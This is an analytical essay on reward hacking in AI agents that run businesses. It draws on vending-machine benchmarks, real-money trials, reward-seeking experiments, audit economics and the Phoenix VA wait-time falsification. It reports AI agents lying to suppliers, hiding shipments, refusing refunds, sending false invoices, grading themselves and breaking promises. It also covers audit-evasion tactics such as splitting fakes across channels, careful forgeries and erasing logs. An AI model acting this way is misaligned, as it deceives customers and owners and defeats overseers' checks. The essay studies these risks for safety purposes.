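The false claim about silicone counts as gaming for the same reason as the exaggerated adverts in the online shop, and the model could not invent a customer. *Learning to Sell* (2026) trained a larger model to bargain with simulated buyers, with a reward based on the seller's gain. The model closed deals on 64.7% of items and violated instructions at a rate of 1.3%. This low rate suggests that a reward for selling need not make a model ignore its other rules, though it does not establish that the model was honest.

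### Agents in charge of a business

An agent that runs a whole business has more opportunities to tamper than a sales model that only writes text and has no records to falsify. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in this role, built *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and trades for a year. Each model's score is its bank balance at the end. Developers may have used business tasks to train these models, but the benchmark only tests them, so the results show how finished models pursue money when asked to.

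Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results from September in which all three new models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its working text, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked for a price of $1.00 without success. It then told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's price list.

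GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, listed avoiding refunds among its successes in its review of the year and wrote that this had saved hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World.

These agents deceived other parties, but the balance that determined their score was correct. The second supplier did charge less for soda, so more money stayed in the account. The refused refunds come closest to making the balance false, because a bank balance leaves out what a business owes its customers, so a business that ignores valid claims looks healthier than it is. If the owners meant the balance to measure the value of the business, withholding refunds would be input tampering, as it is in the online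 shop. But Andon Labs asked the models to make as much money as they could and then counted the money, so gaming is the better description.

A model could score highly without being dishonest. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average in the September comparison, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. The models differ in too many other ways for these comparisons to show how much lying affected earnings.

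Some models may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. In November Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on the benchmark, which simulates a year of running a vending machine. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model recognised the simulation and remembered details from the paper about the benchmark. It assumed a supplier's bankruptcy was staged and a customer's complaint was a test question. It also placed small orders and missed the wholesale prices. A simulated year may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model would behave with real customers, whether better or worse.

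### Businesses with real money

Andon Labs and Anthropic have also put agents in charge of real vending machines, in an experiment called Project Vend. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that chose the stock, prices and suppliers, took customers' requests over an office chat system, and paid people to do the physical work. The first phase lost money through mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). In that phase, the agent was less successful at manipulation than the people it dealt with.

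The second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles at the same time, so nobody can tell which change helped. Drawing on Andon Labs' own account, technews (2026) reports in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* that the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025. A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both managed by AI since April 2026, were still losing money in September.

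The newest test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent businesses and compete to make the most profit. Three leading models each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money and made 12 sales in total. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first without selling anything, because it spent little and lost only $89 per business. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales and lost $203 per business. Ranking by profit over three days favours an agent that hardly trades, which is a flaw in the measure rather than tampering.

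Each agent had a debit card and a way to take payments, so it could have bought its own products. All 12 sales came through Google adverts, and the published results show no sign that any agent bought from itself. An agent would have gained nothing by doing so, because the ranking used profit, which, unlike the online shop's net sales, accounts for the agent's spending.

Gemini 4 Neon twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, which Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do. These false entries misled other companies about who was opening an account. They did not directly change the profit figure, though they may have affected it by letting the business continue its work.

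### Whether any agent has falsified the record itself

The nearest case comes from a different experiment with real money, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), in which seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then switched to the payment company Stripe and sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, and none of the seven agents earned any revenue.

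The invoices were false business records, but whether they were input tampering depends on how the owners count sales. Here the measure was money received, so Qwen was trying to get real payments from strangers by deception, and the failed attempts added nothing to its total. But many companies count a sale when they send the bill. An agent rewarded for billed sales would have tampered with its input by sending the same invoices, earning credit for $12,431 without any customers. The case shows that a current model can produce false sales documents on a large scale, with ordinary business tools and without anyone asking for them. It is not an example of an agent falsifying its books to improve its score, because Qwen appears to have been seeking the payments.

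*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from the site Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong. A language model sorted them and labelled 87, or 2.4%, as metric spoofing. According to the site, these are reports and not verified events. The percentage is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents fake a figure in normal use. Even an accurate complaint about a finished product could not establish that training on the figure had caused the agent to fake it.

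There is no publicly documented case of a language model that was trained on a business metric and learned to alter the records behind it. The agents in these experiments increased actual revenue, or tried to, by misleading people. Premise 3, that training finds and reinforces tampering, therefore has no direct evidence from a business.

The gap is less reassuring than it looks because few of these agents were both trained on an outcome and able to influence its measurement, as the argument requires. AdLlama trained on commercial results but could not alter the click counter. The vending agents handled money and correspondence, but Andon Labs did not train them on the balance. The agent that Bansal and colleagues trained on a simulated wholesaler's profit had no tool for editing a sale. Composer met both conditions. It trained on users' responses and could affect which of its attempts entered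 the data, and it learned to keep its likely failures out.

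## When tampering pays: discovery, cost and detection

Composer risked no penalty by sending a broken call, but most ways of falsifying a business record are riskier. A bank statement may contradict an invented order, and developers who notice can withhold the reward or make it negative. Premise 4 is that tampering earns more than honest work even after accounting for this risk. Premise 3 is that the agent discovers the tampering during training.

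### The break-even chance of detection

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the gain and the risk compare. H is the reward for an honest episode, and T is the reward for an episode in which the agent tampers and nobody notices. The developers have a chance q of detecting the tampering before they update the policy, and if they detect it they replace the reward with a penalty of L. On average, tampering pays if

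(1 − q)T − qL > H

which is the same as

q < (T − H) / (T + L)

Suppose honest work yields a reward of 1 and tampering yields 1.5. If the developers only cancel the reward when they detect tampering (L = 0), tampering has the higher expected reward as long as the probability of detection, q, is below 33%. With a penalty of L = 5, q must be below about 8%.

| Penalty L | Tampering earns 1.1 | Tampering earns 1.5 | Tampering earns 3 |
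|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 2% | 8% | 25% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |

Tampering that adds a little to a good honest result is fairly easy to deter, because the agent risks losing the whole reward for a small gain. An agent with an impossible task is much harder to deter. Its honest reward H is 0, so it has no honest earnings to lose if the reward is cancelled, and tampering raises its expected reward whenever q is below 1.

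*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses nearly the same inequality for someone who submits misleading evidence to support a proposal, but also subtracts the cost of preparing the evidence. For the shop agent, that cost would be time taken from real customers. The paper concludes that random, imperfect checks can still make honesty the better choice. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) finds, in a related model, that the chance of detection and the size of the penalty affect behaviour only through their product. A developer could therefore audit half as often, double what the agent stands to lose, and expect the same behaviour. The paper adds that such combinations are not equally good for the people involved. False alarms are one reason to be wary of rare audits with heavy penalties. If the developers wrongly penalise 2% of honest episodes at L = 5, honest work earns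 only 0.88 on average, and the break-even chance rises from 7.7% to 9.5%.

Training updates tend to reinforce tampering that yields more reward on average, whether or not the policy ever calculates the costs or the chance of detection.

But developers commonly divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which changes the threshold. Suppose three of four attempts are honest and earn 1 each. If the fourth tampers undetected and earns 1.5, its advantage after the division is about +1.73. If the developers detect the tampering and give it −5, its advantage is about −1.73, and −500 would have the same result. In this simplified case, training favours tampering whenever q is below 50%, however large the penalty. Honest attempts normally differ from one another too, so a heavier penalty does help, but only until it is much larger than those differences.

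### Twenty false orders and two phone calls

In the shop, honest work brings in $18,500, and 20 false orders at $50 each raise the dashboard total to $19,500. If the agent loses the whole month's reward when the owners find a false order, tampering increases its expected reward only if q, the probability that they find one, is below 1,000/19,500, or about 5%.

The result is very different if an auditor only subtracts the false orders they find. Each false order then adds $50 if missed and nothing if found, so inventing orders pays unless the auditor finds every one. To deter the agent, the developers would have to deduct more than the false amount. If they deduct a further $450 for each false order found, inventing one pays only if the chance of finding it is below 10%.

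If an agent caught tampering loses the whole month's reward, very little checking is enough to deter it. Suppose the order book lists 400 real orders and 20 false ones, and the owners phone one customer at random. The call has a 20/420 chance of exposing the agent, so its expected reward is about $18,570, slightly more than it would earn honestly. With two calls, the expected reward drops to about $17,700. Inventing more orders doesn't help, because the risk then grows faster than the gain. Two random calls a month would therefore deter any number of false orders, provided that a call always settles whether a customer is real, takes place before the update, and uses a phone number the agent did not supply.

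*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* points to one way around such checks. If the chance of detection depends on the size of a fake, spreading it over several channels can work better than using one. The agent might invent five orders, hold back five refunds and buy ten pans through a linked account. No single figure would look odd, and the phone calls would test only one of them.

### How training comes across an exploit

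A policy can be reinforced for tampering only after it has tried it. Suppose an agent stumbles on an exploit in 1 of every 100,000 episodes. The chance of at least one discovery in N episodes is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᴺ

This is 63% for 100,000 episodes and about 1% for 1,000. Episode length matters a great deal because it limits how many episodes a developer can run. A developer who runs 1,000 coding attempts at once, each lasting 14 minutes, completes 100,000 in about a day. A developer who runs 1,000 shops at once, with each episode lasting 30 days, would need more than eight years to complete as many.

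Experiments with small models support the idea that rarity delays discovery. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on scores from an AI judge and gave a bonus to answers with an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise for the answer itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478 of training. It never did in the other two, and the researchers suspect that the rewarded features were too rare in the model's answers for it to discover the bonus in time. This is gaming, since the model exploited the judge's preferences without altering the scoring, but a policy has to discover tampering by chance in the same way.

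Wang and colleagues also found that exploitation began earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced the two together. False orders have a similar advantage, because training strengthens an honest shop agent's daily habit of entering emailed orders, and entering an invented order takes the same command with different details.

A model that rarely cheats at the start of training can still soon come to cheat often. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, with more than 19 million attempts, and measured how long it took until at least half of the attempts cheated. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point than models that had rarely cheated, and the time also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. Models reached that point sooner when they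 made more attempts per problem. If 1% of attempts cheat, a group of 16 attempts at the same problem has about a 15% chance of containing a cheat that training can compare with honest work, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance. Starting with easy problems and moving to hard ones also made cheating worse.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 also assumes blind search, in which the agent tries unusual actions only by accident. Language models are trained on text about invented sales and padded accounts, and they can work out what a dashboard counts. If a model deliberately tries a false order in 1 of every 20 episodes, it has a better than even chance of discovering the tampering strategy within 14 episodes.

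*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) offers evidence that models don't need a long search to find a way to cheat. It gave 17 models one session on each of 38 research tasks and asked them to reach a pass mark, without suggesting that they cheat. The models cheated 105 times, and every model cheated on at least three tasks. The most frequently exploited tasks resembled familiar ways of cheating in science. On one of them, which involved certifying a model, every agent that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. Agents cheated in 30.5% of sessions on tasks that covered a research process, but in only 2.9% of sessions on tasks built around a specific problem. Both rates include all forms of reward hacking, not only tampering, so they don't measure how often a shop agent would forge an order.

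Reasoning can also lead an agent to exceed a limit it has recognised. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes an agent from the Hugging Face incident that noted its exploit was out of scope and continued anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it." The agent did not have to learn by trial and error that the exploit might work.

An agent's credentials (its passwords and permissions) shorten the search further. An agent that can only read the order book would have to break in to change it, which takes many steps and leaves signs of an intrusion. An agent with permission to enter orders needs only one ordinary command. If it could also alter the activity log, q would be lower because it could remove the trace afterwards.

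### What a month-long episode changes

Developers can collect fewer episodes when each one is slow, but each episode contains more actions. If the shop agent takes 3,000 actions a month and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the exploit, about 3% of month-long episodes contain it. A thousand episodes would then include about 30 examples, whereas the earlier calculation gave a 1% chance of even one.

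Long episodes do make an exploit harder to learn once the agent has tried it. The month's single reward credits the other 2,999 actions as much as the false order. Ordinary sales also vary from month to month. If honest months had a standard deviation of $2,000, developers would need about 72 honest months and 72 dishonest ones to estimate a $1,000 gain from tampering with a standard error of $333. Training doesn't involve this calculation, but the same noise affects training, so an honest month will often earn a higher reward than a dishonest one.

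A fake worth $10,000 would stand out at once against the same noise, but the owners would also notice it and want to know why sales had jumped by half. With slow training, the agent therefore learns most easily from large fakes, which auditors are also most likely to notice. This protects the shop, though less so if the developers pool results from hundreds of shops, because the noise then averages out.

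### Banks, customers, auditors and courts

The best reason to doubt premise 4 is that business records can be checked against other evidence. If an agent invents an order for a pan, the bank has no matching payment and the pan recorded as sold is still on the shelf. A customer whose refund is late complains. Tax authorities and lenders ask for accounts, and courts can compel people to produce documents. An agent that invents one fact therefore has to make it agree with records held by people who have their own reasons to keep them accurate. A sandboxed grader's results usually can't be checked against outside records, so an agent that fools the grader may get a good score without leaving any conflicting evidence.

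Jackson and colleagues make this argument from experience with Composer. They write that a model that cheats in a simulation "simply posts a higher score", whereas users with work to finish are less forgiving, and each attempt at cheating in effect becomes a bug report. They also expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Such feedback should be harder to fake with work that only looks finished.

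Their reasoning holds only if the reward captures what users want, because users' annoyance can deter an agent only by changing the reward used in training. Composer's broken calls had not affected the reward at all, so users' annoyance could not correct them until engineers changed how they collected the data.

A human manager who forges sales may go to prison, and that prospect affects the manager's choices beforehand. A policy has no money or freedom to lose, and a court judgment against the company two years later is also not part of L unless the developers turn it into a penalty and train on it. A model that has learned from its training data that fraud leads to punishment might hold back for that reason, but an update that rewards unpunished fraud would tend to weaken that restraint.

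Developers can record every command an agent runs and often its written reasoning, which gives them an advantage over an employer who suspects an employee. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* examines 57 cases of unprompted cheating and identifies the first step towards it in 51. It suggests watching for access to evaluation data and changes to the scoring while the agent is still working, before the cheating is hidden in an ordinary-looking result. In the shop, a log showing an order without an incoming email would expose the forgery even if the books looked correct. The linked account would be harder to spot, since placing an order is an ordinary action and the company's own payment would appear in the log as an advertising expense or a purchase.

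### The economics of checking

Economists have worked out when checking is worth the cost. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a firm that knows how well its project went and an investor who can find out only through an expensive audit. If the firm owed more after a good year and no one audited it, it would always claim a bad one. Townsend proved that the payment must therefore be fixed whenever there is no audit. Under the best such contract, which resembles an ordinary loan, the firm repays a fixed amount and is audited only when it says it can't.

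The shop agent gains by overstating its results, so the developers should audit high reports rather than low ones. They might give one fixed reward for any month with reported sales of up to $18,000, and a higher one only after an audit has confirmed the sales. For training on business metrics, Townsend's result implies that if an agent can report any figure, developers can let the reward rise with that figure only where somebody verifies it.

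Townsend then showed that random audits can do better than fixed rules about when to audit, because the threat of an audit keeps the firm honest and most of the time nobody has to pay for one. If there is no limit to how much a penalty can hurt the firm, audits can be almost arbitrarily rare, but their probability must stay above zero for the threat to exist. In the illustrative model, with an audit that always detects tampering, raising L from 5 to 50 cuts the necessary audits from about 8% of episodes to 1%. If an audit costs $1,000, the average monthly cost falls from about $77 to $10.

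Townsend assumes that an audit reveals the truth without error, but a shop's auditor can miss false orders. Townsend also assumes that the firm understands the penalty and responds to it. The effect of L on a policy instead depends on how training uses it, and dividing by the standard deviation can cancel most of a heavy penalty.

Some of the auditing also has to be independent of what the agent reports. An owner who investigates only suspiciously good months gives the agent a reason to report results just below the level that raises suspicion. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had language models choose how to report the factors behind an answer, knowing that an audit might follow. The models overwhelmingly suppressed factors when the chance of an audit depended on what they reported, and overwhelmingly told the truth when it did not. In a calculation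 with 600 artificial cases, truthful reporting became the best choice in 98.4% of them once 10% of the auditing was independent of the report.

The models almost always followed these incentives when a table listed the payoff of each choice. When they had to infer the payoffs from a description of the audit, they chose the truthful report much less often. So a company cannot assume that telling a shop agent about random audits will deter it from tampering. Penalising the tampering that audits find during training could deter it, but the agent would have to tamper first to learn from the penalty.

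### Falsified waiting times in Phoenix

A well-documented human case shows how a falsified performance record can survive for years among people who have reason to doubt it. In 2013, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, had a goal of seeing patients within 14 days. Waiting times affected the ratings and pay of some managers and doctors at its Phoenix hospital.

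Some clerks shortened recorded waits in two ways that would be called input tampering in an AI agent. For existing patients, the scheduling software counted the wait from the date the patient wanted to be seen. Some clerks looked up the next free appointment and entered its date as the one the patient wanted, so the recorded wait was zero. New patients' waits began only when a clerk created an appointment or added them to the official waiting list, and some clerks kept the requests on paper for weeks before doing either.

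The hospital's director claimed that half of new patients had received a primary care appointment within 14 days. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) put the share at about 16% for the month the claim was based on. The director had already received an award of $8,495 and a 1.5% pay rise. The review identified 28 patients with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died, but could not establish that the delays caused the deaths.

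The investigation began with allegations to the inspector general's hotline, mainly from two doctors from the hospital, one of them retired. Investigators then took random samples of appointments and looked for the earliest sign that each patient had asked for care. The VA Office of Inspector General's interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), found that 226 new patients had waited an average of 115 days, compared with 24 days in the official data. Investigators interviewed 79 employees involved in scheduling, and 30 said they had entered the wrong date.

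This partly supports the argument that real records are hard to falsify. Patients knew how long they had waited, doctors saw the effects, and the medical files still held evidence missing from the scheduling data. Outsiders exposed the false figures when they compared the files with that data.

But many people had known long before. The VA Office of Inspector General had issued 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005, and a 2010 VA memorandum described many of the same tricks. Regional reviews in January 2012 and May 2013 found that Phoenix was breaking the scheduling rules, and it still had not fully complied in July 2014. In June 2013, an assistant at the hospital noticed that a wall chart gave an average wait of 36.8 days, while one veteran had been waiting for more than 60. The assistant warned colleagues to check the method before the director reported the figures elsewhere.

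The people who detected the problem did not stop the rewards. In the payoff model, q must therefore be the chance that somebody both detects tampering and changes the reward in time. If a finding sits in a report for two years without anyone acting on it, q is zero for every reward given during those years.

### Late checks and shared records

The VA took back the director's award and pay rise during the investigation. Developers can similarly undo the effects of a reward by restoring an earlier version of the model, but they lose anything useful it has learned since then, and they have to know which update to go back to.

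Suppose checks eventually expose 60% of the shop agent's tampering, but only 5% before the update on day 30. With H = 1, T = 1.5 and no penalty, a 60% detection rate by the time of the update would be more than enough to deter tampering, but 5% is far too little. The developers could delay each update until three months after the month it covers, when most complaints and disputed payments would have arrived. But if the next month's data had to come from the updated policy, they would get three updates a year instead of twelve. They could instead apply penalties later to old episodes, but they would then be training on the behaviour of a model that has since changed, which is why Cursor avoids old data.

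More checks help only if they can fail separately. Three independent checks that each catch half of all tampering together catch 87.5%. If all three read the same order book, they still catch only half, because an entry that gets past one gets past the others. The dashboard, the monthly accounts and a report to investors can seem to confirm a figure independently when all three repeat a single entry by one agent.

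In Phoenix, too, the national waiting-time data could not independently confirm the hospital's figures, because the hospital had reported them. Some of the scheduling system's audit controls were switched off, which limited investigators' ability to tell whether anyone had maliciously altered the data. They could recover the true waits for patients in the medical files, but not for people whose requests existed only on printouts that staff had destroyed.

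The shop's bank records are a better check because the bank keeps them itself. They would expose an invented order, but not the pans the agent buys through a linked account. Phoning customers would help only if their numbers came from the payment company or the courier. If the numbers came from the order book, the agent could have supplied one that it answers itself.

### Weaker incentives for what an agent can fake

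After the interim report, VA also removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why an employer might sensibly do this. When pay depends on the parts of a job that are easy to measure, workers shift their effort away from the rest. Teachers paid by test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, and workers paid by the piece may neglect quality. The harder it is to measure the other parts of the job, the weaker the incentive on the measurable part should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

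Their model also covers measures that workers can influence through activities the employer doesn't want, with "the manipulation of accounting figures" as the example. A simple case shows the effect. Suppose an agent divides its effort between selling, s, and faking sales, f. The measure counts both as s + f, but the owner benefits only from s. The agent receives a share α of the measure and bears an effort cost of s²/2 + kf²/2, where a larger k makes faking more laborious. It does best by choosing

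s = α and f = α/k

and the share that leaves the owner and agent best off together is

α = k / (k + 1)

If faking takes nine times as much effort as selling, the best share is 90%. If the two are equally easy, the best share falls to 50%, because half of what the measure records will be fake.

This advice does not directly apply to a trained policy. An employee on half commission may decide that forging a sale isn't worth the effort. If a policy's reward is halved, the forged month still earns more reward than the honest one, and if training divides by the standard deviation, every advantage stays the same. The closest equivalent is to give sales less weight relative to measures the agent cannot fake as easily, or to leave sales out of the reward.

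Acemoglu recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined areas of work. Confining an agent reduces what it can reach, which bears directly on premise 1. Simplifying the metric is less reliable, because net sales is about as simple as a business measure can be and an agent can still raise it by inventing a single order.

### Tampering that audits miss

Even good audits can shift the remaining tampering toward kinds that are harder to detect. Suppose a shop agent's early attempts include 900 crude forgeries, which the developers detect 80% of the time, and 100 careful ones, which they detect 5% of the time. With T = 1.5 and L = 5, a crude forgery earns −3.7 on average and a careful one earns about 1.18, while honest work earns 1. If the updates follow these averages, training makes crude forgery rarer and careful forgery more common.

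At first the developers detect 725 of the 1,000 forgeries. If the agent later makes 1,000 careful forgeries instead, they detect 50. This 93% fall in known incidents would look encouraging to the developers, even though the number of forgeries has not changed. Deng and colleagues warn more generally that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to hide it.

This outcome requires a careful method that beats honest work and that training can find. If every available forgery has a q above the break-even chance, the same selection favours honesty. Developers can sometimes raise q that far by checking a second source, as with the two phone calls for invented orders. They can't tell whether they have succeeded from the number of cases they detect, but they can plant forgeries of their own and see how many the auditors find. This tests the auditors only against methods the developers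 have thought of.

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Paul Christiano imagines this process across a whole economy. AI systems run factories, investments and defence, and people judge them by results because the details have become too complicated to follow. Early on, a factory colludes with its auditors and reports an excellent quarter without any real revenue. People respond sensibly by training on the corrected figures, adding large penalties for fraud that comes to light later, auditing the auditors and installing more sensors. The systems learn to avoid anything that will look suspicious next year, which for a long time means behaving well. Eventually they disable the machinery for detecting problems, leaving no trace in any report.

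The story, which Christiano did not offer as a forecast, assumes that alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expected. It also requires machines to have built most of the sensors and communications that people rely on. In the discussion below the story, a reader asked why an AI inspector would not earn a reward by exposing the plan. Christiano answered that it could if people could understand the evidence, so the story requires plans that do not look clearly bad to people even after every flaw has been pointed out. Today's business fraud is much easier to explain. The shop's owners would understand a false order as soon as someone showed it to them, so their auditors need only find it before the update.

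## What training on a fakeable measure teaches a model

If nobody finds a false order before the update, training makes everything the agent did that month more probable, including the forgery. Premise 5 is about what else the policy learns from this. It might learn only to enter fake orders in one brand of shop software, or it might learn to work out what any grader counts and supply it. In the second case, it would also falsify waiting times if a hospital put it in charge of appointments. The shop's records would look the same in both cases.

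### Whether an agent comes to want reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that we shouldn't assume an agent trained with rewards will want them. In the update rule, reward only scales a change to the parameters. Turner therefore sees it as shaping the agent's habits of thought, which need not include thoughts about reward.

Turner imagines someone who trains an AI to tidy a room by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever helped the AI deal with rubbish and bins. If the AI later understands what the button does, it could seize it, but pressing it would only train the AI to press buttons, and its training has given it no reason to want that. On this view, Cohen and colleagues are wrong to expect the reward signal itself to become the goal, at least under common training methods.

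The shop's records could still be at risk. Turner's AI leaves the button alone because training has never reinforced pressing it, but a shop agent that has earned more reward by entering a false order has been reinforced for doing so. It can acquire a habit of forging orders without having any concept of reward. Turner's argument therefore matters most for premise 5. A habit of forging orders would be of little use with hospital appointments, but a desire for reward would apply in both settings.

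*Physics of RL*, a post that models the question mathematically, starts from the similar premise that a policy could in principle earn full reward from a memorised table of good actions, without representing reward. But a language model can reason about its grader before it acts. If attempts that include such reasoning score higher, training will reinforce the reasoning, just as it reinforced attention to rubbish in Turner's example. Whether this happens depends on the training, so a general argument about what reward is cannot settle it.

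Some models represent their graders internally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings by Anthropic. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, steering the model against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was helping the model earn reward. This does not show whether the model would satisfy a grader against the wishes of the people it works for.

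### Two copies with opposite beliefs

As long as a grader rewards what users want, a model that does what the grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what users want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

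Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work reliably, because models suspect a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user. The researchers therefore trained the model to hold beliefs about these preferences, using about 4,600 invented documents for each belief, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described what each party preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no such behavior to imitate.

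A single belief also gives an ambiguous result, because a model that learns what the grader rewards may infer that users want the same thing. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European Union law favoured a coding style, and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. Each comparison therefore sets the grader against another authority and uses two copies of the model. For one copy, the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python and users prefer ordinary loops. For the other, the preferences are swapped. The measure is

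grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f, users don't) − rate of f (users want f, grader doesn't)

where f is the compact style. If the first copy uses it in 70% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is +40 percentage points and the model sides with the grader. A gap of −40 would mean that it sides with users. For averages across styles, the researchers compared log-odds instead of percentages, because a style that already appears in 98% of programs can rise by only two points.

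They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, the last two of which they expected to matter little to a model writing code. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The gaps between those other authorities changed comparatively little, so the change in o3 was not just a general increase in obedience to anyone with a preference. The grader's gap clearly grew on short Python problems, but results were mixed on real-world agentic programming exercises.

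Coding style is harmless, so the researchers ran the same test on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted editing tool, but could then finish the job only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing; leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the job finished | Gap |
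|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the same rate before reading the documents, so the 87% does not mean that the documents taught it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty brought the rate down, but believing that the leadership wanted honesty had almost no effect when the grader rewarded finishing the job. In one run, the model made the promise and broke it after its reasoning had mentioned the leadership's view of broken promises and the grader's unit tests, and had described its own plan as "explicit deception".

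The effect also appeared on a second test, *log falsification*, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader made little difference to the early checkpoint's behavior but a large difference to the late one's. This test is the most like the shop, because the model decides whether to write a false record. Unlike in the shop, the false report did not affect any actual reward, so the test measures willingness to falsify for a grader, not success at it.

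The researchers checked their method by training three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps pointed to the right authority in nearly every case. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's lean toward graders. A change in the gap is therefore better evidence than its absolute size.

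They then tested two reward hackers trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. These models had learned to pass coding tasks by tampering with the test files. On the compact coding style, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for another open model, Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned. Reinforcing tampering had apparently made gpt-oss-120b much more responsive to whatever else it believed graders wanted. No other experiment tests premise 5 for tampering more directly, though this one covered only programming.

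The o3 results come from one training run, mostly short tasks, and checkpoints that OpenAI never released as products. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended belief. The researchers considered other explanations for the trend, including that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, and concluded that none was adequate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives an example that needed no documents. When a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number and a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even ones, the model answers 4.

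### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training can also spread a tendency that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for this that biologists already knew as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that is visible in the model's output,

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

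Here s is the amount of the trait in an attempt, ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that attempt's probability, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Suppose 10% of the shop agent's attempts include reasoning about what the dashboard counts, and one update makes those attempts 20% more probable on average. Their share rises to 12%, whether or not the reasoning caused the higher reward.

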